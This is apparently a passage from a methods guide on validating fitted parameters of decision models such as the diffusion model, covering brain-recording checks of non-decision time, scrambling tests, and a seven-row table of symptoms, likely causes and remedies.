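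Brain recordings can check non-decision time in a similar way. Rinkenauer and colleagues recorded the electrical activity that precedes a hand movement, and their results suggest that speed and accuracy instructions affect processes outside the decision. This conflicts with Smith and Lilburn's fits, in which non-decision time was nearly the same under both instructions. Both results could be right for their own tasks, and recording brain activity during the moving-dots task would help to resolve the conflict.

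### A checklist of symptoms

The observer can also check a parameter by scrambling the part of the data it should depend on. For a learning or forgetting rate, that is the order of the trials. The standard diffusion model does not use trial order, so reordering the trials does not change its fitted parameters. For that model, the observer can shuffle the labels that mark trials as easy or hard, which should remove any difference in drift rate between the two groups.

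The order of the checks below matters, because a model of the wrong form can cause all the later symptoms.

| | Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated behaviour doesn't resemble the real behaviour | The model has the wrong form | Change the model before interpreting any parameter |
| 2 | Estimates lie at a bound | The agent succeeds or fails almost every time, or the parameter is standing in for a process the model lacks | Adjust the difficulty; widen the bound and see whether the estimate follows it; add the missing process |
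| 3 | Estimates of two parameters are strongly correlated | The parameters trade off in the fitting, or they really go together in these agents | Simulate agents whose parameters are independent; if the correlation persists, vary the inputs, add response times or combine the parameters |
| 4 | Estimates drift over a session | Practice, tiredness or a new strategy | Give more practice beforehand; fit each part of the session separately; let the parameter change over time |
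| 5 | The fit or the estimates survive scrambling | The parameter reflects something that scrambling leaves intact, such as difficulty | Collect data in which the two vary separately, for example with long breaks to reveal forgetting |
| 6 | A change in the task moves the wrong parameter | The change affected more than one process, or the model assigned its effect wrongly | Fix the parameters that the change can't have reached; compare other models; look for an outside measurement |
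| 7 | People's ranking changes on another day or in another task | Too few trials, real change, or a parameter that depends on the task | Collect more trials; fit the sessions jointly; limit the claim to the task and occasion |
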